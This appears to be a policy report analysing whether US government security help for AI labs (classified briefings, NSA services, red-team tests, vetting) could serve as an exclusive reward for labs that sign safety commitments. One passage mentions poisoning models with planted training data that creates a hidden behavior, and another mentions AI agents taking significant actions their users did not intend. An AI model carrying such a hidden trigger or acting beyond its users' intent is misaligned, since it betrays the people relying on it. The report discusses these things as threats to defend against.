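# Classified Threat Briefings and State Security Help as Exclusive Benefits for AI Labs

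## What governments offer AI labs, and why it could reward cooperation

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have become targets for foreign intelligence services. Government security agencies can warn a lab about who is attacking it, help it check the people it hires, test its defenses and advise it on guarding its data centers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to offer such help to willing companies.

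A government decides which labs receive classified threat briefings and security help, so it could use them as a reward. Labs that accept shared commitments on safety or security would get them, and labs that decline (hereafter "outsiders") would not. Whether that would work depends on how much the labs want the help and how firmly a government could withhold it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

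### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American research organization, built its study of AI security around weights because using a stolen copy costs far less than producing the weights from scratch. Producing them takes data, training methods and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

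A lab also cannot supervise the use of a stolen copy. It can normally watch how customers use its model, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a stolen copy runs on a server in another country.

For a state, the attraction goes beyond saving money. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino warn that an adversary with access to a lab's weights and research could replicate American capabilities, speed up its own work and exploit weaknesses in systems already in use. A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publicly warned that China-based companies were distilling American models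 on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026).

People are also a security risk. Model weights run to terabytes, but RAND points out that an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there.

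The protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff of AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
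|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

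RAND treats the classes as thresholds on a continuum, so the dollar figures are approximate. Up to SL3, a rich company can probably buy most of what it needs from commercial security firms. From SL4 up, the attacker may be a state that can intercept communications, recruit or plant an employee, and keep trying for years. Government help matters more at these levels because the people who know most about such attackers tend to work for other governments.

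Governments have threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how, and what they are targeting. It might be a list of internet addresses that an intruder uses, or a report that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a particular research team. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping foreign spying, including spying by employees whom a foreign service has recruited or planted. It uses threat intelligence, along with interviews, background checks and investigations.

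Officials classify much of this material, restricting who may see it because they judge that disclosure would harm national security. Often the way an agency learned of a threat is more sensitive than the warning itself, but an attacker who sees the warning may work out how the agency got it. The United States has three main classification levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. In a classified briefing, an agency shares threat intelligence only with people who have a security clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning a job-related reason to see it.

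### Why a lab might stay out, and what could bring it in

If several labs agree to test their models for longer before release, or to let auditors in, they take on extra expense and delay. A lab that stays out avoids both and still benefits from whatever the agreement achieves, such as a lower chance of disaster or a calmer public. Each lab may therefore think the agreement is a good idea but prefer that only the others sign it.

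An exclusive benefit can give a lab reason to sign commitments it would otherwise reject. Economists call such a benefit a club good, meaning something valuable that an arrangement gives its members and can deny to outsiders. Let *c* be the burden of the commitments on a lab, *s* what the lab itself gains from adding its signature (a slightly safer industry), and *b* the value of the security help to the lab, minus the trouble of accepting it. Without the help, a lab has reason to sign only if *s* > *c*. If members get the help and outsiders never do, the condition becomes *s* + *b* > *c*.

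Real help won't be that clean. Say that an outsider can pick up a fraction *f* of its value anyway, from public warnings or by hiring former intelligence officers. Say also that the lab expects the government to go through with a refusal only with probability *p*. Then the lab has reason to sign if

*s* + *p*(1 − *f*)*b* > *c*

An example with invented figures shows how quickly the incentive to sign can shrink. Suppose the commitments cost a lab $50 million a year, the help is worth $60 million, and the lab gains $10 million from signing apart from the help. If only labs that sign get the help, signing is worth $70 million, so the lab signs. Now suppose half the help's value leaks to labs that don't sign, and there is a 50% chance that the government would really refuse them the rest. The help is still worth $60 million, but it adds only $15 million to the case for signing. Signing is then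 worth $25 million, so the lab stays out.

Published research is the extreme case. If a government pays for a better way to secure a model server and publishes the method, every lab can read it without leaving less for the others. In the formula, *f* is then 1 and the benefit drops out, however good the research is. RAND's security levels, for example, have probably helped labs a good deal, but no lab had to promise anything to use them.

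An exclusive benefit works only if members value it and someone can withhold it from outsiders. Security help can fail either condition. A lab that releases its weights publicly has little use for help in guarding them, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. The September warning about distillation was not exclusive, because the agencies published it. A closed briefing for cleared staff looks far more promising, at least in principle.

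### How the proposal developed

RAND's 2024 report provided the benchmark used in this debate. It focused on measures that labs could take themselves and did not cover government action.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI labs could not reach the necessary level of security without government help. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the labs' security would not stop a determined foreign intelligence service and that their research secrets needed protection as urgently as their future model weights. The help he wanted included security clearances for researchers and penetration testing by the NSA. He worried about the race with China, in which an unprotected lab would be a weak point.

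President Biden took up a milder version that October. In the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), which AGORA reproduces, he told agencies to give AI developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information.

In 2025 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed that agencies share threat intelligence and security expertise with AI labs, and that the labs in return share what they see. CSET acknowledged that some intelligence would be too sensitive to pass on because it could expose sources or methods, but agencies could still teach what they had learned from running secure facilities. CSET also warned that even developing the option to protect some model weights from state attackers could take years, since a lab has to guard a model while huge numbers of strangers are using it. It suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies,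 could act as the agencies' point of contact. This was meant to save effort, but it would also mean that the association's members get help before other labs do.

Rosen and Covino's proposals came closest to what the government then did. They wrote in spring 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had hacking abilities the company judged too dangerous for public release. The NSA already ran security partnerships with other industries through its AI Security Center, and they wanted it to extend these to AI labs and data centers, for voluntary threat detection and analysis. They also asked the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to set up channels for warning industry at suitable classification levels.

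Aschenbrenner, CSET, and Rosen and Covino all want protection for the leading labs in general, but none of them makes it conditional on a safety commitment. CSET wants more transparency from labs, but it looks to legislation if they won't disclose voluntarily. Rosen and Covino come closer to a conditional benefit when they suggest that the government might require accreditation of outside auditors for procurement purposes. That requirement would apply to government purchasing, and they attach no conditions to security help.

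Making the help conditional is therefore a further step, and it is in tension with the reason given for offering it. If stolen weights endanger the whole country, they do so even when the lab that lost them had declined to sign an agreement.

### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In section 4(c), he gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The work runs through the NSA's AI Security Center, in consultation with the President's science and technology adviser.

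The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help:

- Sharing threat intelligence. The text specifies no classification level, so an unclassified bulletin would count.
- Joint AI red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses before a real one does.
- Assistance with personnel vetting, meaning checks on whether a lab can trust someone with sensitive access. Vetting may or may not end in a security clearance.
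- Support for joint security research and development that companies "cannot undertake alone".
- Better physical and cyber security at data centers.
- Technical support similar to that which the government gives the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military.

The officials have to develop partnerships, but the word "may" lets them leave out any item on the list and still comply. The list does not name classified briefings or counterintelligence, although vetting and threat intelligence both contribute to counterintelligence. The closing provisions of NSPM-11 make the whole memorandum subject to available funding and rule out any legally enforceable right against the government, so a lab could not use it to demand a briefing in court.

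Several other agencies already deal with the labs. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide for specialists considering government work, covers most of them.

| Agency | Relevant work | Part in section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity; home of the AI Security Center | Central |
| Department of War | The NSA's parent department and a dominant buyer of military technology | Shared responsibility |
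| Department of Energy | Oversees 17 national laboratories, some with classified facilities | Shared responsibility |
| Director of National Intelligence | Leads collection and analysis on foreign AI | Shared responsibility |
| FBI | Investigates cyber intrusions and foreign spying inside the United States | None |
| CISA | Defends civilian government networks; coordinates security for critical infrastructure | None |
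| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce Department) | Tests labs' models under voluntary agreements | None |
| Treasury | Leads a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds | None |

It is odd that section 4(c) gives the FBI no task, since the bureau's director is among the officials to whom Trump addressed NSPM-11 and catching foreign spies in American companies is FBI work. The number of agencies in the table also makes the help harder to use as a reward, because a lab that the NSA turned away could still try the FBI or CISA. Trump told agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies, but only "when practicable".

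The NSA has a second role with the same labs. Under an executive order of June 2026, labs can voluntarily share new models with the government before release, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to fall under the program.

### What the public knows about delivery

On 4 October, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. The Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and antitrust regulator, would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job includes coordinating the government's engagement with AI firms, though Geller (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*) found no role in it for CISA.

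The NSA soon adopted the new vocabulary. On 20 October, NSA (2026) announced guidance from its "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the AI Security Center under another name. The guidance sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend. Any lab can download it, so it has no value as a reward.

There is less public evidence of the partnerships themselves. On 8 December the NSA said it was collaborating with labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement did not name any labs or foreign services. According to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), the agency appeared to be answering reports that it was considering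 sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that labs had paused such work under NSA pressure. An agency answering such reports has good reason to stress how helpful it is, so the statement is decent evidence that some collaboration exists but poor evidence of how much.

Other public accounts are no more detailed. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the early-access program without saying which companies took part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In November, military investigators said they were helping companies guard against spies, while some executives called the assistance one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying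 allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

Secrecy is normal in intelligence work, but it makes these benefits harder to use as a reward. A lab deciding whether to sign an agreement has to believe that members receive something outsiders don't, and it could not tell from the public statements who receives anything.

### Voluntary, with no safety commitments attached

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the partnerships as an offer to willing companies, and LexBlog's legal summary, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), calls them voluntary. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 does not require companies to test their models, publish a safety plan or accept an audit. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump told agencies to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, while allowing waivers for purposes such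 as threat intelligence sharing, but that policy concerns the government's own use of AI.

Shared safety commitments now exist, but they are separate from the government's offer of security help. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) places Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting and adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. NSPM-11 predates the accord by almost four months, and under section 4(c) a lab that refused to sign the accord could still ask the NSA for help.

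## What each kind of help does

Security help for an AI lab ranges from a phone call about one job applicant to a data center that costs tens of billions of dollars. A rich lab can already hire security firms, subscribe to commercial lists of malicious web addresses and recruit retired intelligence officers, so government help adds something only where a state has knowledge, powers or people that the lab can't buy. Some forms of help provide much more of this than others.

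### Briefings and warnings

In a classified briefing, an analyst might explain that a foreign government has ordered one of its intelligence services to obtain model weights, how that service got into chip companies, and how long it tends to wait before acting. Commercial security firms see what attackers do on their customers' networks. They don't intercept a foreign government's messages or run sources inside its spy agencies, so they can rarely tell a lab what an attacker is planning. American agencies already give classified briefings to companies that run critical infrastructure, and the Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes something similar for AI labs.

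A warning about a specific target is narrower and more urgent. An agency might tell a lab that someone has just registered a web address resembling that of its login page, or that an intruder has spent two months inside a supplier's network.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), sorts threat intelligence by who can use it. Strategic intelligence, such as an assessment that a state wants a lab's weights, suits executives. Operational intelligence, which describes a hacking campaign and its methods, suits managers and analysts. Tactical intelligence consists of details that a security team can use at once, such as an intruder's internet addresses. One industry expert interviewed for the study said that the government sends too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would guide an executive.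 This claim comes from a single interview, but it is plausible because commercial security firms also sell tactical data.

A briefing therefore helps mainly by influencing how much a lab spends on security. Moving from SL3 to SL4 costs money and slows researchers down, and an executive who has seen evidence of a state operation will find the expense easier to justify. More briefings don't necessarily improve security, though. Mitch and colleagues warn that a security team given more information than it can process may miss the item that would have stopped an attack.

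The NSA was seeking this kind of relationship with labs well before NSPM-11. Kristina Walter, who ran its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a few partnerships with leading AI companies. She wanted to share what the NSA knew about states targeting or misusing AI.

### From an intercepted message to a lab's engineers

In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence officer messages a colleague about a plan to pose as recruiters, email the engineers who run an American lab's model servers and lure them to a fake sign-in page. An American agency intercepts the message.

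Agencies can't intercept everyone's communications, so they divide their effort according to the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranking of what American intelligence should look for. Mitch and colleagues want officials to check that threats to AI labs rank high enough in it. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI technology. That might turn up plots against American labs, but foreign AI technology is a different subject from threats to those labs.

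An analyst then has to recognize what the message is about. If the officer uses the internal code name of an unreleased model, an analyst who has never heard the name may overlook the message. The Cipher Brief's article raises a related worry that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American security officials do.

Next, the agency decides whether anyone outside may learn of the plot. If the lab blocks the fake page an hour after it goes live, the foreign officer may wonder how the lab knew, and the agency could lose its source and many later warnings. The agency might also prefer to keep watching to learn who else is on the target list. The lab would want to know immediately, but it has no say in the decision.

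If the agency decides to share, an analyst writes a tear-line, a version of the report with a lower classification or none. The name comes from paper reports, where the shareable text sat below a line at which the reader could tear the page. The full report identifies the foreign officer and the intercepted channel. The tear-line might contain only a warning that fake recruiters are emailing AI engineers, with a list of the web addresses and sender accounts. That is enough for an engineer, who can block an address without knowing who registered it.

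Mitch and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies send tear-lines to a single lead agency, which would pass them to the labs' security teams. Their interviewees complained that the government has so many points of contact that companies get confused.

Engineers at the lab search the mail logs for the sender accounts, block the addresses, reset the password of anyone who signed in on the fake page, and check what those users' accounts accessed. They report back even if they found nothing, because a negative result helps analysts see how far the campaign has spread. The lead agency combines and anonymizes the labs' reports for the intelligence agencies. Any lab that found traces of the attack gets more detail in return.

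### Where a warning gets stuck

A tear-line can't always include the useful information. Suppose the intercepted message instead shows that the foreign service has found a flaw in one brand of network switch, and that only three people abroad know about the flaw. Any sentence that mentions the switch could expose the source.

The agency may then brief a cleared executive in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room approved for highly classified material. The executive reads the report there and learns which switches to replace. But the engineer who runs the switches has no clearance, so the executive isn't allowed to explain the problem. Even an unexplained order to replace one brand of switch over a weekend would hint at the secret.

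The executive can ask the agency to write a tear-line or to clear the engineer, though clearance may take months. The executive can also hide the change in a larger one, such as replacing all the older network equipment. That may work, but it is slow and expensive.

Mitch and colleagues write that sharing classified information with cleared staff allows closer collaboration but limits who else in the company can know. It also requires access to a SCIF. They note that Google already handles classified data, while newer labs may lack the facilities. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the government should speed up clearances for key industry staff. The choice of staff matters, because a lab with five clearances will be tempted to give them all to executives, when it would be better protected if two went to the people who run the servers.

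Speed matters most for tactical warnings. An attacker can change a web address in an afternoon, so a warning that takes two weeks to review may be useless by the time it arrives. But an assessment that a state wants a lab's weights will probably still be true next year. So classified briefings are better suited to slow decisions about budgets and buildings than to stopping an attack under way.

The NSA also shares some unclassified but nonpublic threat information with defense contractors. According to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, partners of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center sign a non-disclosure agreement to protect what the two sides exchange. For a government that wants to reward labs, this may be a better channel than the classified one, because engineers can act on the warnings without a clearance and outsiders don't get them.

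### Finding recruited or planted staff

Labs have already hired a fair amount of counterintelligence expertise. According to Constantin, who draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, OpenAI hired from the CIA and put Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, in charge of corporate security. Anthropic recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Meta bars its other staff from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

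Former officers know how a foreign service chooses, befriends and pays people, but they don't take the government's files with them when they leave. A lab can see that an engineer copied an unusual number of documents on a Sunday, but not that the engineer met a known foreign intelligence officer while on vacation, which an agency might know. Investigators can also seek a warrant, follow a suspect and make an arrest.

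The help is most valuable when the agency and the lab each have part of the evidence, but the agency may find it hard to give the lab an answer it can use. An informal warning may be enough for a lab to reject a job applicant with a false identity, since labs turn down most applicants anyway. It probably isn't enough to dismiss an employee of four years, because managers may have to justify the dismissal to the employee or a court with evidence that they can't show or haven't seen. They could move the person to work that doesn't involve access to the model weights, but investigators may want the suspect left in place to learn more, which leaves the lab at risk of theft during the investigation. If the tip was wrong, an innocent person may lose their career.

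Nevo also suggests help for employees. Labs and agencies would agree on procedures for staff to report threats and suspicious approaches, and anyone who could single-handedly undermine a critical system might eventually need special protection.

All of this takes investigators' time. An agency can send the same tear-line to ten labs with little more effort than sending it to one, but it has to investigate each suspected spy separately. Personnel vetting is more routine.

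### Tests by government hackers

Several labs already run red-team exercises with their own staff or outside firms. According to Mitch and colleagues, government teams can add classified knowledge of how Chinese and Russian hackers work. The Pentagon's Cyber Assessment Program, for instance, uses intelligence reporting in its tests, so a team can copy a real attacker's methods without telling the target how the government learned them.

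Government teams can also run longer tests. CISA's red team once spent eight months on an operation against a civilian agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months, judging by the providers' websites that Mitch and colleagues looked at. A spy who wants model weights may be willing to stay hidden in a network for most of a year, and a short test can miss the weaknesses that such an intruder would find. Government teams have also worked on isolated classified networks, which are probably the closest existing equivalent to what an SL5 lab would need.

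Nevo proposes more aggressive tests, which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead every quarter. Their teams would break into buildings, deceive staff and use zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Some tests would begin with an employee's login, to see what a traitor could steal.

It isn't clear who would run all these tests. Testing six labs every quarter would mean 24 tests a year, and a team that spends eight months on one network can finish only one or two in that time. The government would need many more teams, or much shorter tests that gave up the advantage of patience. Mitch and colleagues report that government red teams already struggle to keep staff and meet the Pentagon's demand, and that CISA's team shrank in early 2025.

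Zero-days raise the tear-line problem again. If a government team gets in through a secret flaw, it can tell the lab and lose a valuable tool, or it can leave the most important finding out of its report. The government's advantage in finding such flaws may also be shrinking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, is already strong at finding them.

Some labs may hesitate to let government hackers near their intellectual property. Mitch and colleagues suggest that these labs start with a "purple team", in which the attackers work openly beside the lab's defenders. The defenders watch each method and fix their detection as they go. This approach gives up surprise, but it probably teaches the defenders more per day of an expert's time.

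Private companies may be better than intelligence agencies at testing the models. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that intelligence agencies carry out test attacks on the labs' infrastructure while private machine learning firms try to poison the models, for example by planting training data that creates a hidden behavior. This division seems sensible because experience breaking into networks doesn't teach anyone how to corrupt a training run.

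A lab should also ask what a promised "red team" would do. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects. Writing specifications for top-tier red-team tests came second for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that no satisfactory standard exists yet. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and helped design the study, so the high ranking deserves some caution.

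### Network protection, and how existing programs perform

The NSA already provides free cybersecurity services to the defense industrial base, and NSPM-11 lists similar support as something labs might receive. NSA (2024) describes four of them:

- Protective DNS checks each web address that a company's computers try to reach and blocks the ones on a list of malicious sites.
- Attack surface management scans the company's internet-facing machines for weaknesses.
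- Threat intelligence collaboration provides non-public warnings and lets companies put questions to NSA analysts.
- Autonomous penetration testing uses AI to attack the company's internal network and find holes. In a small pilot, companies found more than 25,000 vulnerabilities and quickly fixed thousands of serious ones.

The NSA built the program for small businesses. A large lab can buy filters, scans and automated tests, so the main attraction is the intelligence the NSA adds. DC3 (2024), a leaflet from the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, describes the filter as combining commercial threat feeds with the NSA's own information.

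The share of blocked connections that comes from the NSA's own indicators (technical traces of an attacker, such as a web address) seems to depend on the customer. NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024) gives a total of 4 billion blocked connections, of which more than 140 million, or about 3.5 percent, came from those indicators. But for a group of more than 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe, the NSA counted 3.4 million blocks, of which 3.2 million, or 94 percent, came from its indicators. One infected computer can try the same address thousands of times, so neither percentage measures the share of attacks stopped. Still, the difference suggests that NSA data matters most to companies that foreign intelligence services particularly care about, which probably include leading AI labs.

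By 2024 the free program had enrolled 1,000 of more than 100,000 eligible companies, or about 1 percent. Some of the others had probably never heard of it, and the NSA could hardly have served them all at once. Neither problem should arise with half a dozen famous AI labs, so the low enrollment is weak evidence about the labs.

In the NSA's best example, it found that several companies that carry cargo and troops for the military were using software with known flaws, which attackers were trying to exploit. It alerted the companies, which patched their systems within hours and confirmed that nobody had got in. The warning was specific, and the recipients could act on it. In another case, a private security company supplied the information and the NSA passed it to the contractors under attack. Labs could pass some warnings like these to one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members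 already share information about threats.

The NSA chose these examples, and the same review does not report how many warnings came too late or repeated what a company already knew.

The Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs a separate sharing program for defense contractors, called DCISE. Executive Gov's *DCISE Reaches 1K Voluntary Partners for Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program* reports its 1,000th voluntary member and lists free malware analysis among the benefits. Executive Gov also reported that in 2026 the program set out to recruit more companies after a pause in admissions, advertising threat data "up to 95 percent unique" compared with commercial sources. That figure is a maximum, and unique data isn't always useful.

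In 2025, DC3 produced 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators, or roughly 470 indicators a day, and held 26 meetings and outreach sessions with individual companies (DC3, 2025). Even if every session was with a different member, fewer than 3 percent of members had one. Software can send indicators to any number of companies, and DC3 is building a platform to do so automatically. Time with an analyst who can answer questions is much scarcer, so it would be a better reward.

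Both programs choose members based on their military work. The NSA requires a defense contract or access to non-public defense information. DCISE requires a company to be an active contractor or subcontractor that handles controlled unclassified information, according to Executive Gov. A lab that meets those requirements can apply without making any safety commitments. The NSA's AI office also has a military focus. Its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes its purpose as securing AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base.

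Another model is the energy industry's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), in which electric utilities share network data so that analysts can compare it with government intelligence. The Cipher Brief's article recommends similar tailored support for AI labs but gives no evidence of how well CRISP works. The approach is appealing because the secret information can stay with the analysts, and the company learns only what they found on its network. But a lab would have to let outsiders see data about its traffic.

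Independent evidence on government sharing is less favorable than the agencies' own reports. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department had made only "limited progress" in improving information sharing in 2017 and 2018. Mitch and colleagues cite that audit when they write that companies barely used many federal sharing forums, or that the forums didn't improve the quality of threat information. They also cite a 2019 survey of companies that use threat intelligence, in which only 15 to 18 percent of respondents named a government program as their main source. A company's main source isn't necessarily its most valuable one, since a company that buys nearly all its data might still avoid a breach because of a single call from the NSA.

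The survey figure and the audit's main finding both combine classified and unclassified material, so neither shows whether cleared recipients got the classified material in time to use it. The interviews by Mitch and colleagues come closer to answering this. Interviewees complained that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. Anyone setting up a program for labs could measure this directly by recording how long each warning took to arrive, whether the lab already knew, and what the lab did next.

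### Guarding data centers

Labs and their cloud providers can pay for fences, guards, cameras and searches for hidden microphones. A state knows more about subtler attacks. For example, computers give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing, and intelligence agencies have long experience of shielding equipment to block them. Nevo also wants agencies to release more of their anti-tamper technology, which protects hardware from physical interference and which the government has sometimes kept to itself. Once chipmakers built that technology into standard products, though, it would be as available to outsiders as published research.

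Nevo's larger proposal is a new kind of data center. Nevo believes no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The government would begin with a feasibility study and small prototypes, which could run finished models but not carry out the main stage of training. It would then build full-scale sites with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they operate the Energy Department's national laboratories.

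Space in such a building would be an unusually exclusive benefit, because the number of servers is limited and entry is restricted. It would also take years to become available, so it can't do much to persuade a lab deciding now whether to sign an agreement. The offer in NSPM-11 to improve data center security could mean anything from a site visit to major construction. The memorandum separately orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, but these are for national security agencies.

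### British practice

Britain divides this work between two agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises on physical and personnel security. The public record is clearest on written guidance. The NSA's 2024 review describes guidelines for building secure AI systems that the NSA published with the British cyber center, CISA and 20 other international partners. The British center also joined the NSA's later guidance on deploying AI systems. Both documents are public, but private advice from the two British agencies would be easier to reserve for members.

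### Comparing the forms

The ratings in the table are rough judgments. "Usefulness" means how much the help adds to the security a rich lab can buy. Help is easy to deny if an agency could refuse it without knowingly letting an attack continue. Specific warnings and counterintelligence are among the most useful kinds of help, but they are hard to deny. Red-team tests look more promising as a reward, provided the government can find enough people to run them.

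| Form of help | Usefulness | Scarcity of government staff | Ease of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefings | Medium: they inform executives, who may be unable to tell their engineers | Medium | Easy |
| Warnings about a specific target | High if they arrive quickly and engineers can see them | Medium: someone must write and approve each tear-line | Hard |
| Counterintelligence support | High | High: each case needs investigators | Hard when there is a known suspect |
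| Red-team exercises | High against state attackers | High | Easy |
| Network protection services | Low to medium: labs can buy most of it | Low for automated services, high for analysts' time | Easy, but the loss may not hurt much |
| Physical security advice | Medium | Medium | Easy |
| Government-built secure data center | Potentially very high, but years away | Very high | Easy |

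## Whether AI labs want the help

Two leading AI labs have asked the American government for classified intelligence, but asking takes little effort and doesn't show that they would accept commitments in return. Labs also spend their own money on security, which is better evidence that they worry about spies.

### What labs have asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied in March, asking for classified and unclassified channels between AI labs and the intelligence agencies, similar to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) through which companies in finance, energy and other sectors exchange warnings. Labs and agencies would use the channels to share threat intelligence and any signs of foreign actors misusing AI models. Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances for industry staff and regular cooperation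 with the agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked the government for classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage. Lehane also asked it to speed up facility clearances, which let a company handle classified information and could take a year or longer to get. But the stated purpose of the clearances was to let labs build custom models for national security agencies. A company can want a clearance for the government contracts it opens up and care much less about the briefings it also makes possible.

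Lehane wanted the government to shield companies from state AI laws in exchange for knowledge and some access. Legislators had already proposed 781 such laws that year. Classified intelligence was one item on the list of what the partnership would provide. Incentives for companies to join were a separate item, and included an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. OpenAI would not have needed to propose these incentives if it had thought threat intelligence alone would bring companies in. Lobbyists ask for as much as they can, so the letter doesn't show what OpenAI would accept, but it suggests that an offer of security help alone would leave out what OpenAI wanted most.

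Google asked for less. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains a sentence recommending "expanded threat sharing with industry", next to a proposal for joint research on securing chips and data centers. In *AI and the future of national security*, Google also called for closer public-private work on cyber defense, citing Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that American officials attribute to China. Google already handles classified data, so it may have had less need to request a new channel.

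The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) contains no request for clearances or classified briefings. The Forum, whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for more national security testing of models and better information sharing among the relevant agencies. It noted that only the government has certain intelligence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it wanted that knowledge for testing what models can do, which has little to do with catching spies. An industry association usually asks for things that all its members can support, and two of the six were asking for classified intelligence that same month. The omission suggests that the others didn't consider it a priority, though the Forum may have kept to its usual subjects.

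Anthropic's enthusiasm may also be less useful to a government than it looks, because a lab that already favors testing may sign a testing agreement without any reward. In the same submission, the company said labs should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. Judging by its letter, OpenAI seems closer to a lab that a reward might sway.

The Action Plan gave the labs only part of what they had requested. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommended that the Department of Homeland Security run an ISAC for AI to share information about security threats across American critical infrastructure. That group is much larger than the leading labs, and a warning sent to thousands of power companies and hospitals can't contain much secret material. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still welcomed the plan's focus on "security coordination".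 NSPM-11 came closer to the labs' request in June 2026, although section 4(c) doesn't promise the classified channels that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted.

The 2025 submissions are therefore decent evidence that some labs would accept free help. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered safety commitments in exchange for intelligence, so the submissions provide little evidence that a lab would delay a model or admit an auditor to get that help.

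### How experts rank it

Gekker and colleagues asked people from several sectors what would most improve AI security. They began by interviewing five of the 30 people they had invited. Two worked for the American and British governments, one in industry, and two for nonprofit or independent organizations. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, and used the notes to help draw up a list of 60 possible projects.

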